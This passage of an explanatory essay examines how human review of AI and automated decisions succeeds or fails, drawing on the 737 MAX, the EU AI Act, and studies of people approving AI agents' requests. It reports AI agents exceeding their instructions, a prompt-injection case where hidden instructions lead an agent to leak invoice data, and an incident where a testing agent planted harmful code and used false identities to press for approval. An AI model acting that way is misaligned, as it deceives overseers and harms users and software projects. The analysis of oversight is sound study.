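In practice, many organisations discourage reviewers from overriding a system. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, writes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that people can exercise judgement over a system only if they do not fear consequences for overriding it. Its examples include Poland's employment service, which used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had the authority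 to change the category, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but their targets rewarded them for the number they sent out. In the opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you* (2026), McClune complains more generally that European law requires a person who can override the system, while the systems penalise that person.

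Reviewers may put their company's interests first without being threatened. The EDPS cites a study by the European Commission's research centre of 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, which found that they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, whether or not the company had stated those interests. The consequences of mistakes also push reviewers towards approval. Everybody notices the delay when an engineer refuses a good plan, but the storm that reveals a bad plan may come after the engineer who approved it has retired.

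An organisation can reduce this pressure by letting reviewers refuse a plan without giving an argument, which matters most when nobody understands the plan well enough to give one. Different people then review the plan, and anyone who overrules the refusal does so in writing, under their own name. Managers should judge a reviewer on many cases with known outcomes, never on one refusal that turned out to be unnecessary. Some good plans will still be rejected or delayed, but for a decision like the relay settings the loss is usually small.

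### When nobody answers

Every approval stage needs a rule for what happens when the approver is unavailable. The rule can be refusal by default, where a proposal lapses unless someone approves it, or approval by default, where it goes ahead unless someone objects. Approval by default means a proposal can go ahead without anyone having reviewed it.

For the two thousand relay settings, refusal by default is clearly better. If nobody answers for a month, the grid keeps its old settings, which engineers understand, and a few more customers lose power than necessary. Under approval by default, an unexamined plan could be installed in every relay in the region because one engineer was on holiday.

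The difference grows with the number of unanswered requests. Take the discerning reviewers from the earlier calculation, who refuse 80% of disastrous plans, and suppose that 100 out of 10,000 plans are disastrous and that a fifth of all requests go unanswered. The reviewers examine 80 of the disastrous plans and approve 16. Under refusal by default, those 16 are the only ones to take effect. Under approval by default, the 20 that nobody examined take effect too, for a total of 36. Refusal by default also holds up 1,980 good plans, and the people waiting for them have a reason to pay for more reviewers. (They also have a reason to press the existing reviewers for quick signatures.)

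Rejecting a proposal by default when no reviewer answers is safe only if doing nothing is safe. Suppose a power line is overloaded and the AI system proposes to disconnect 40,000 customers within two minutes, before the overload spreads. If nobody answers and the proposal lapses, the whole region may lose power. Approval by default would be better here, but it would be safer still for the engineers to authorize the system in advance to disconnect up to 50,000 customers for up to half an hour when a measured overload passes a set level. Anything beyond those limits would still need a reviewer's approval.

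Stopping a rollout of new relay settings halfway can be worse than finishing it or never starting. If an engineer halts it after a thousand relays, the grid runs on a mixture of old and new settings that nobody has simulated. The approval therefore also has to cover the intermediate states. Either each batch must be safe alongside the old settings, or the operator must be able to restore every relay quickly.

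### Combining several checks

An operator might ask three teams to check the same plan and let it proceed only if all three approve. Suppose that each team misses 20% of bad plans. If their mistakes are independent, so that a miss by one team makes a miss by another no more likely, the chance that all three miss a bad plan is:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%

Out of 1,000 bad plans, eight would get through. Now suppose that 10% of bad plans fool all three teams for the same reason, while each team still misses 20% overall. Of 1,000 bad plans, 100 get past everybody. Each team misses another 100 of the remaining 900, or one in nine. If those other misses are independent, the number that get past all three teams is:

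100 + 900 × (1/9)³ ≈ 101, or about 10.1%

More than twelve times as many bad plans get through, although no team has become worse. The operator could not discover this by measuring each team separately, but it could give two teams the same 1,000 known bad plans and count the ones that both miss. Independent teams would have about 40 misses in common, while the teams in this example would have about 111.

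A fourth team with the same weakness would catch only about one more of the 101 plans. A much poorer check that misses half of all bad plans, but does not share the weakness, would catch about 50. Adding a different kind of check is usually more useful than adding another good one of the same kind. Extra checks also block some good plans. If each of three teams independently refuses 10% of good plans, only 73% pass all three.

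A shared briefing is probably the easiest common cause of error to overlook. If all three teams read the AI system's own summary of the relay settings, they will all miss any danger it leaves out. At least one team should work directly from the settings and write down its view before it hears anyone else's.

The teams may also rely on the same model, such as a single simulator or an AI assistant that shares its training with the system that made the proposal. A second simulator helps only if its makers did not copy the first one's assumptions.

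A shared deadline can weaken every check at once if all the teams drop their slowest tests to meet it. A shared employer can have a similar effect, which is one reason to bring in outsiders such as embedded evaluators.

### How the Boeing 737 MAX passed review

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, mounted in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in certain flight conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one of two sensors that measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft in March 2017. False readings from a sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and on another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both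 aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, traces the approvals through an estimated 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews. It severely criticizes both Boeing and the FAA, but its central facts come from Boeing's own documents and managers.

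MCAS escaped close scrutiny partly because of how Boeing described it. In June 2013, Boeing employees planned to present it as an addition to an existing function, the speed trim system. They warned in their minutes that if they emphasised a new function, there might be "a greater certification and training impact". Neither Boeing nor the FAA classified MCAS as safety-critical, a label that would have brought a stricter review. Boeing stood to lose time and money from that review, and it supplied the description that helped MCAS avoid it.

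In March 2016, two senior managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speeds. One of them, chief project engineer Michael Teal, later told the committee's staff that he had not known that MCAS used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that one of Boeing's own test pilots had needed more than ten seconds to react to it in a simulator. Federal guidance assumes that pilots react within four seconds, and the test pilot called the results of the delay "catastrophic". Teal said that he had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom he formally supervised.

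Hours after the managers approved the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. Boeing did not re-evaluate the more powerful version or analyse what would happen if parts of it failed.

In 2015, a Boeing employee asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. After a test flight in June 2016, an engineer asked whether its repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague didn't think so, but said a pilot could "fight the MCAS input" and gradually end up with the aircraft badly out of balance. That is close to what happened on both flights. Christiano's case for review assumes that people can confirm a flaw once someone points it out. At Boeing, people pointed out the crucial flaws, but colleagues dismissed their concerns before they reached anyone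 at the FAA who could have refused approval.

#### Reviewers with the same weaknesses

To review the programme, the FAA relied on its own staff and on authorised representatives, Boeing employees who checked the company's compliance on the agency's behalf. At least four of these representatives knew about the test pilot's ten-second response time, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. One had agreed to the plan to present MCAS as part of the speed trim system. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

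They also worked to the same deadline as everyone else. Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and the programme's general manager called "the value of a day" one of their mantras. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots who already flew the previous model. Across Southwest's orders and options, the discount could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. Emphasising how new MCAS was could have delayed the programme and triggered the discount.

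The FAA's own specialists were poorly placed to compensate. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) is by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that the panel found too few FAA specialists on the project, and that those few had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS. The panel also concluded that the FAA could not properly have assessed how Boeing proposed to certify MCAS, according to the aviation news service AIN (2019). *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* (Shepardson and Freed, 2019) reports the panel's finding that the documents Boeing submitted never evaluated MCAS as one complete function.

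The problem of small steps appeared here as well. American rules let a manufacturer certify a new version of an old aircraft by assessing mainly the parts that changed and those the changes affect. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the FAA had followed this procedure, and that it worked for separate changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects. The panel recommended evaluating how every change affects the whole aircraft, including its crew. It also warned that as systems become more complex, an aircraft may comply with every applicable rule and still be unsafe.

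The US Transportation Department's inspector general reached a similar conclusion in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*. According to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*, the inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed established processes, but the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

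An engineer could have explained in a few minutes that one faulty sensor might make MCAS push the plane's nose down repeatedly. The case is therefore weak evidence about systems that nobody can understand, but it shows how an institution can approve something dangerous even when a short explanation would have revealed the danger. People reviewing an AI system's relay settings could face the same deadlines and incentives, and they would have no colleague who could explain the settings.

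Investigators studied this case because it went wrong, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review notes that American airlines had only one passenger death in more than ten years under this certification process. The process evidently caught many dangers, mostly in designs that somebody understood.

#### What the reforms changed

Regulators grounded the aircraft after the second crash. The safety issues in the FAA's review (2022) included the single sensor, the repeated commands and how far MCAS could move the tail. Boeing changed the software to compare both sensors, activate only once in each event and leave the pilots enough control to overcome it. Pilots must now train for the aircraft in a simulator.

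Congress changed the review process with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command, and how those systems can fail. The FAA must approve the company employees who act on its behalf, and managers who interfere with their work face penalties. Before the FAA delegates approval of a new critical feature, it must check the design's assumptions about how people will react. These changes address the lack of information and freedom to object that mainly hindered the reviewers at Boeing.

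It is harder to say how much safer the new process is. In early 2021 the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2021) was still urging the FAA to implement the act without delay. The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations, but the inspector general found it unclear whether the agency's oversight structure could identify future high-risk problems at Boeing. The reforms would not help much if the manufacturer did not understand the system either, because it would have no adequate explanation to disclose.

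### What European law requires of overseers

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024. Its Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use, through measures that match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply the system in such a way that its overseers are able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

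- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state.

Article 14 adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum, and it sets no two-person rule for power grids.

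These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Systems in use before the relevant date generally stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Depending on how regulators interpret "significantly", a provider might be able to change a system a great deal through minor updates and still keep its exemption.

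The grid operator's engineers could probably satisfy Article 14 without understanding why the relay settings work. They would need to know what the AI system is good and bad at, understand what its output means, and have the power to reject it. The article does not require them to reconstruct the system's reasoning, which is sensible if other evidence can show that the settings are safe. Without such evidence, an operator could meet the legal requirement and still have no good basis for approving the settings.

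Whether the article applies to the relay system may depend on how its provider describes it. The 2026 regulation clarifies that an AI system has a safety function if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems that serve only purposes such as "performance optimisation" or "service efficiency" do not count. Relays protect equipment and people, so the case for a safety function is strong. But a provider could say that its product only reduces the number of customers who lose power. Boeing's employees made a similar choice when they called MCAS an addition to the speed trim system.

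Enforcement will also be difficult. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily handle a requirement for effective oversight. An inspector can confirm that a stop button exists and works, but it is much harder to establish that a tired engineer would press it at the right moment. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the act's emphasis on providers does not adequately address how a system's design and the overseer's circumstances cause automation bias. The grid's AI supplier can warn engineers about over-reliance in a manual, but only the grid operator decides how many proposals each engineer must review in a morning.

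### Mistaken assumptions about oversight

The EDPS paper describes a dozen common assumptions about human oversight and gives a case against each. One is that a system will stay within the conditions its designers planned for, or hand control to a person when it leaves them. In 2016, a Tesla in its automated driving mode failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal. A system that does not recognise an unusual situation cannot be relied on to hand over control. The EDPS therefore recommends built-in safeguards that halt or change a system's behaviour in conditions it is not equipped for. On the grid, a program could block new settings whenever the weather or the load falls outside the range of the simulations.

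A decision can still be automated in practice when a person makes the final choice. From 2017, police in Durham, England, used an algorithm to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision but often followed the rating. The European Data Protection Supervisor advises organisations to presume that a decision is automated when people depend heavily on a system's recommendations, and to set up their oversight accordingly.

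Organisations also assume that their overseers have real authority. In 2020 the UK's exam regulator used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm, so its members could not have prevented the result even if they had understood every line of the calculation.

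The EDPS is cautious about explanations for a different reason. They can show how a system usually works without revealing where it fails, and a coherent explanation can make a flawed output more persuasive. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, participants chose antidepressant treatments less accurately when they saw a wrong recommendation with an easily understood explanation. Grid engineers who ask the AI system to explain its relay settings would run the same risk, because a clear account of why the settings handle ordinary storms could reassure them about a storm that the account does not cover.

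The paper cites the 737 MAX as evidence against the assumption that people and machines together perform better than either alone. It says the pilots came to distrust MCAS and hesitated or struggled to override it. The House committee's findings suggest a simpler explanation for much of this: Boeing had removed MCAS from the manual, so most pilots did not know it existed.

These cases are all failures that the EDPS chose as illustrations, so they do not show how often oversight works. They are more useful for showing how the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out can fail in practice.

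The EDPS also objects to using human oversight to justify deploying a poor system. The makers of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, relied on doctors to catch its mistakes, but many doctors lacked the time or the understanding to challenge it. An organisation that expects people to catch errors may also test the system less before using it. If the grid operator ran fewer simulations because its engineers would check the settings anyway, the engineers would lose most of the evidence they rely on.

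## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

The discerning reviewers in the earlier calculations refused 80% of disastrous plans, but that figure was an assumption. In three experiments published in 2026, people decided whether to approve an AI agent's requests, and every group refused fewer than 80% of the bad ones.

### One dangerous command among harmless ones

Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs programs on a user's computer. By default, it used to ask permission before running a command or changing a file. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on several of its plans. In this mode, a separate AI model called a classifier reviews actions for danger in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment behind the change.

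Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

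Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures in this table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding a human check to the classifier would have raised the number of dangerous commands stopped from 937 to 943. The testers refused 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, or about 5%, compared with 13.6% overall. If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused about 16, so the two checks seem to share a weakness. Perhaps some of the commands had fewer obvious signs of danger.

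Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Some of the testers' decline may reflect who reached 50 requests, since those people may have been clicking quickly from the start.

Records of real use are hard to interpret. Claude Code's users approve 97% of individual permission requests, but this alone doesn't show carelessness, because attentive users would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. When Claude asks them to approve whole plans, they reject 39%. They evidently read plans more closely, but they may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they catch.

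If the testers approved harmless requests at the same 97% rate, then by the earlier formula their approval would multiply the odds that an action is dangerous by 0.864 ÷ 0.97, or about 0.89. Their review would therefore remove only roughly a tenth of the risk.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. An AI model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who approve actions by hand may do riskier work. The percentages would also shift if the monitoring flagged harmless sessions more readily in one mode than in the other.

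#### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. Auto mode lets agents work for longer without interruption, and Anthropic's business customers who use it submit about 25% more code changes. The testers also had no project of their own at stake, so a destroyed file would not have harmed them. People would probably check more carefully if a command could wipe their employer's database. It is difficult to guess how much more they would catch, but even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss most of them.

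A classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands, so false rejections matter too. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 routine actions from the company's staff and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented to the action. For example, asking an agent to tidy up a proposed code change does not authorise it to overwrite the project's history.

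Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. That advice is consistent with its results if a careful person with few requests to review does much better than the testers did, but the experiment didn't include such a person.

### Requests that are hard to understand

Anyone who read the planted commands would have seen that they were dangerous, so a tester who missed one probably hadn't read it. The experiment therefore measures attention, not how well an attentive engineer would judge two thousand relay settings that nobody can explain.

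Many ordinary requests give even an attentive reader little information to judge them by. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request was too uninformative to judge. For instance, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it means approving whatever code the file contains.

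Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether better information helps reviewers. In their main example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks permission to send. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file's name is unremarkable. To see the problem, a reviewer has to connect the permission request with something the agent did several steps earlier.

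Eighty volunteers each judged twelve requests, half of them unsafe, on one of four screens. The first gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a full chronological log. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, plus a sentence that stated the combined effect of the action and the earlier steps and linked to the supporting events. The last column of the table shows how approval changes the odds that a request is unsafe, calculated with the earlier formula.

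| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Comprehension questions right | Median time | Odds multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16 seconds | 0.60 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23 seconds | 0.48 |
| Instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 39 seconds | 0.37 |
| Combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33 seconds | 0.28 |

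Reviewers who understood more made better decisions, and most of the improvement came from giving them the facts. Also stating the combined effect reduced unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this could be chance, since the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. There was no further reduction when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests when shown only the facts, and 7 of 30 when also shown the combined effect.

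The study is exploratory because it had only 20 people per screen and no preregistered analysis. Half the requests were unsafe, so its reviewers had good reason to be suspicious. Reviewers who see one unsafe request in a thousand would probably miss a larger share of them.

Something also has to produce the helpful sentence on the fourth screen. Hossain and colleagues designed a monitoring program that traces which files an agent made from which others. In a separate test without human reviewers, it detected 107 of 120 violations. A reviewer who relied on its summaries would probably never learn of the other 13. No program can yet state what all two thousand relay settings will do together in every storm. The study shows that people judge better when given an explanation they can follow, but the harder case, where no such explanation exists, has not been tested.

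### Why some reviewers did better

Reviewers refused far more in Yan's (2026) experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who approved each action separately blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions that the task required.

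The difference from Anthropic's 13.6% probably has several causes. Yan's participants reviewed only 18 requests, written in plain language, and seven of the 18 deserved refusal. The participants also had to decide whether a possibly useful action exceeded the task, while Anthropic's testers had to notice a destructive command. Hardly anyone objected to the agent's request to phone the airport to confirm a flight, which was one of the seven.

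Another group wrote standing rules before the day began. For spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, they could tell the agent to go ahead, to ask first or never to do it. Their blocking rate for overreaching actions was about 20 percentage points lower than that of participants who decided every action as it came. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them, and they approved 67% of the overreaching requests, compared with 40% for people who had written no rules.

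It isn't clear why. Participants who wrote "never" didn't see the requests they had forbidden, so the answers to those requests came from more permissive people. Yan also recruited some of the rule-writing group later, without random assignment. Perhaps some participants felt that writing rules had already dealt with the risk. The groups reported similarly high levels of control over the agent, so a manager who asks reviewers whether they feel in control will learn little about what they let through.

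### Automation bias and approval fatigue

A tired reviewer may approve a request without reading it, while one with automation bias may read it, notice something odd and still defer to the machine. In one experiment, pilots received a false automated alert to shut down an engine, and all of them did. In interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would only have reduced the engine's power.

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to follow bad advice or to overlook a danger that the machine didn't point out. An engineer might approve a strange relay setting because the AI system recommends it, or never check a rural power line because the system's list of risks doesn't include it. A record of good advice makes both mistakes more likely, because a reviewer who has seen the system be right 500 times has sensible grounds for trusting it, even if its next answer is dangerously wrong.

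Many users eventually turn off the requests that cause approval fatigue. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that supervision is particularly hard for software developers because they must watch agents across several projects under time pressure.

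Fatigue cannot explain most of what the 1,053 testers missed, because they approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Bringing in fresh reviewers every ten minutes might raise the refusal rate from 5% back to 17%, which is still very poor. The testers may have started out expecting a coding tool's requests to be routine, and rest would not change that.

### Supervising a machine can wear away the skill it takes

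In 1983 Bainbridge, a cognitive psychologist who studied industrial plant operators, traced their loss of skill to how designers divide the work. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operators, who must then handle the most difficult cases with little daily practice. Between these cases, operators watch a machine that hardly ever fails, which is exhausting. Bainbridge concluded that operators of automated systems need more training than their predecessors.

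Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising AI agents is part of what makes people worse at it: "oversight degrades the overseer". People who mostly approve an agent's work have fewer occasions to look for evidence or compare alternatives, and they begin to take shortcuts. Experienced developers, for example, treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

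They also describe how weaker reviewers could produce a worse system. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate agents. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds fluent and confident, training can favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make the next review even less careful. The search for plans that pass review, described earlier, then continues with reviewers who are increasingly easy to satisfy.

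The argument is plausible, but the evidence so far is indirect. It comes from developers' self-reports of losing concentration and from an experiment that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. Neither measures whether the same reviewers catch fewer errors after a year of supervising agents. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent requests permission to act, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. Settling the question would take a study that follows reviewers for years.

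#### Programmers who learned with an AI assistant

There is better evidence that AI help can stop people from acquiring a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 programmers completed two short tasks using a Python library (a set of ready-made code) that was new to all of them. A randomly chosen half got an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

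The programmers with the assistant scored 17% lower and were not significantly faster. The gap was biggest in debugging (finding and diagnosing errors in code), the skill closest to what a reviewer does. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to practice, because the programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone. An earlier pilot with 20 people found an even larger loss of understanding, though the assistant did save time in the pilot.

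Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. The four who let it write everything averaged 39%. Another four, who kept asking it to fix or check their code, averaged 24% and took the longest of any group. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%. The highest average, 86%, came from two people who had the assistant write the code and then asked it questions until they understood the result. A conscientious reviewer would do roughly the same, but two people is a very small sample. All of these participants also chose their own methods, so the keener learners may have picked the better ones.

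Other trials have had conflicting overall results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one with 211 participants in which access to an AI assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, mainly among those who used it to explain concepts. In other trials, with 1,222 participants in total, AI help lowered later unaided performance, mostly among people who asked for solutions rather than hints. Across these trials, people kept learning if they used AI to understand the work rather than to do it for them.

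Approving an agent's proposals resembles handing the work over. Shen and Tamkin expect larger losses of skill with agents than with the chat assistant in their experiment, because users of agents don't even have to think about what to ask. Their experiment lasted about an hour and involved learning a new skill, so it doesn't show how quickly an engineer with twenty years' experience of relay settings would lose an old one.

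### A reviewer who refused

People sometimes stop a harmful action under pressure. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, with internet access and the developers' safety filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), one agent tried to insert harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to press for its approval. A human reviewer on the project refused to approve it. A member of the public, suspicious of the code, had opened it in an isolated environment built for that purpose.

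An outside student who had warned the project told Reuters (2026) that the replies made him wonder whether he was wrongly accusing someone. He then checked his suspicion with an AI chatbot that was not involved in the dispute, and still believed it.

The conditions were much better than in Anthropic's experiment. The reviewer maintained a real project and had a specific warning to consider. The code also needed someone's approval to get in, so doubt was enough to stop it. Under these conditions, human review worked against an agent that was trying to deceive people, a better result than one would expect from the 13.6%.

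It was only one decision, though, and people could recognise that kind of danger once they looked. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on "human vigilance". Another software project had a worse outcome that spring. Its maintainer objected to an incorrect fix that an AI system had apparently written, but eventually merged it after receiving a series of machine-written justifications.

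### What a manager can change, and how to measure it

The simplest change is to ask for fewer approvals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says people cannot approve every action of an agent that works through long chains of steps. It recommends requiring approval at set points, chosen by risk and reversibility, and reviewing actions in batches. On the grid, an engineer could review a week's minor relay changes as one package that begins with their total effect on each power line. Claude Code's users examine plans more closely than single commands, so the engineer may also examine the package more closely than individual changes.

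In a larger decision, a reviewer can more easily overlook one bad setting among forty good ones. A summary of the combined effect may not reveal the problem. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, such a summary didn't help reviewers when the violation depended on several connected steps. The agent may also depart from a plan after a person has approved it, so a separate program should compare each action with the approved version and send any difference back to the reviewer.

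#### Independent information

Reviewers need facts that don't come from the system they are reviewing, but human reviewers usually see the system's account first. Anthropic's classifier is given the user's messages and the agent's commands, but none of the agent's commentary. Anthropic wanted to prevent the agent from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision, and found that the classifier did worse when it was also given the agent's messages and the results of the commands.

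Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers write down their own view before they see the AI system's recommendation, which protects them from anchoring on it and leaves a record for later. A grid engineer might first note which lines look vulnerable and how they would expect the settings to change. A very different proposal from the AI would then be a reason to investigate. This takes work, so it suits a few large decisions but is impractical for hundreds of small ones. AI-written explanations and critiques may also help, but they have their own risks.

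#### Planted test cases

A manager can find out what reviewers miss by planting requests with known flaws among the real ones. As in Anthropic's experiment, approving a planted request should have no effect, so the software has to intercept it. Planting also gives reviewers some reason to keep looking, because it makes flaws less rare. The grid's engineers, who review two hundred proposals a year, would see a truly dangerous one about every five years. With ten planted cases a year, about one request in twenty would be flawed.

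The manager should also plant requests that are sound but unusual, because the reviewers could otherwise score perfectly by refusing everything. Suppose ten engineers together review 100 flawed and 100 sound test cases in a year, and refuse 70 of the flawed ones and 20 of the sound ones. Their false-acceptance rate is 30% and they approve 80% of sound requests, so their approval multiplies the odds that a request is flawed by 0.3 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.38.

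With 100 flawed cases, the engineers' true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 79%. For one engineer who refused seven out of ten, the true rate could be as low as 35% or as high as 93%. The results are precise enough to judge the arrangement as a whole but much too rough to rank individual engineers.

Planted cases are also limited as a test for systems nobody understands, because somebody has to understand a flaw well enough to plant it. Engineers who catch every planted error have shown that they are paying attention and know the familiar mistakes, but they may still approve settings that fail in a way nobody has thought of.

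#### Time limits and practice

Judging by Anthropic's figures, a review session should probably end well before the fiftieth request, but the right limit depends on the work. A manager can find it by planting test cases at different points in the session and comparing how many of them reviewers catch at each point. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching how long each review takes. If reviewers spend as little time on a complicated request as on a simple one, or get steadily faster while approving the same share of requests, they may have stopped reading. A third sign is that they no longer ask for more information when the stakes rise.

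Such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, as they acknowledge, and reviewers can learn to look careful without reviewing carefully. An engineer who knows that short reviews look bad can leave the request open while doing something else. The data are safer with someone who uses them to adjust breaks and rotations than with someone who sets bonuses.

Reviewers have to keep doing some of the work without AI to preserve the skill that Bainbridge worried about. The grid's engineers could calculate the settings for a few lines by hand each year and compare them with the system's. A manager under pressure will be tempted to cut this practice first, because nothing visible goes wrong for years after it stops.

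#### Which refusals were right

A refused plan never takes effect, so nobody automatically finds out whether the refusal was correct. A second team can examine the refused plans, along with a random sample of the approved ones, without knowing which were which. Suppose the team agrees with only 10 out of 40 refusals. If each unnecessary refusal delays a plan by a week and each correct one prevents a blackout, this is an excellent record, even though the reviewers may seem too cautious. The results may also show that engineers who feel uneasy about a plan but can't explain why are right often enough to deserve attention.

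A decline in refusals over several years is harder to interpret, because the system may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped checking. Planted cases help distinguish these explanations. If reviewers still catch as many planted flaws as before, they are probably approving more because the proposals are better, at least in avoiding familiar kinds of mistakes.

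## Checking a result without understanding how it was reached

A reviewer can sometimes confirm that a claim is true without knowing how anyone reached it. For example, they can check a factorisation by multiplying the factors. For some harder claims, computer scientists have devised quick checks and proved limits on how often a false claim can pass. These limits hold even if the claim comes from a system that is far more capable than the reviewer and is trying to deceive them. But the checks work only for claims that someone can state exactly, which excludes some of what the grid's engineers most want to know about their relay settings.

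### A random test for a matrix product

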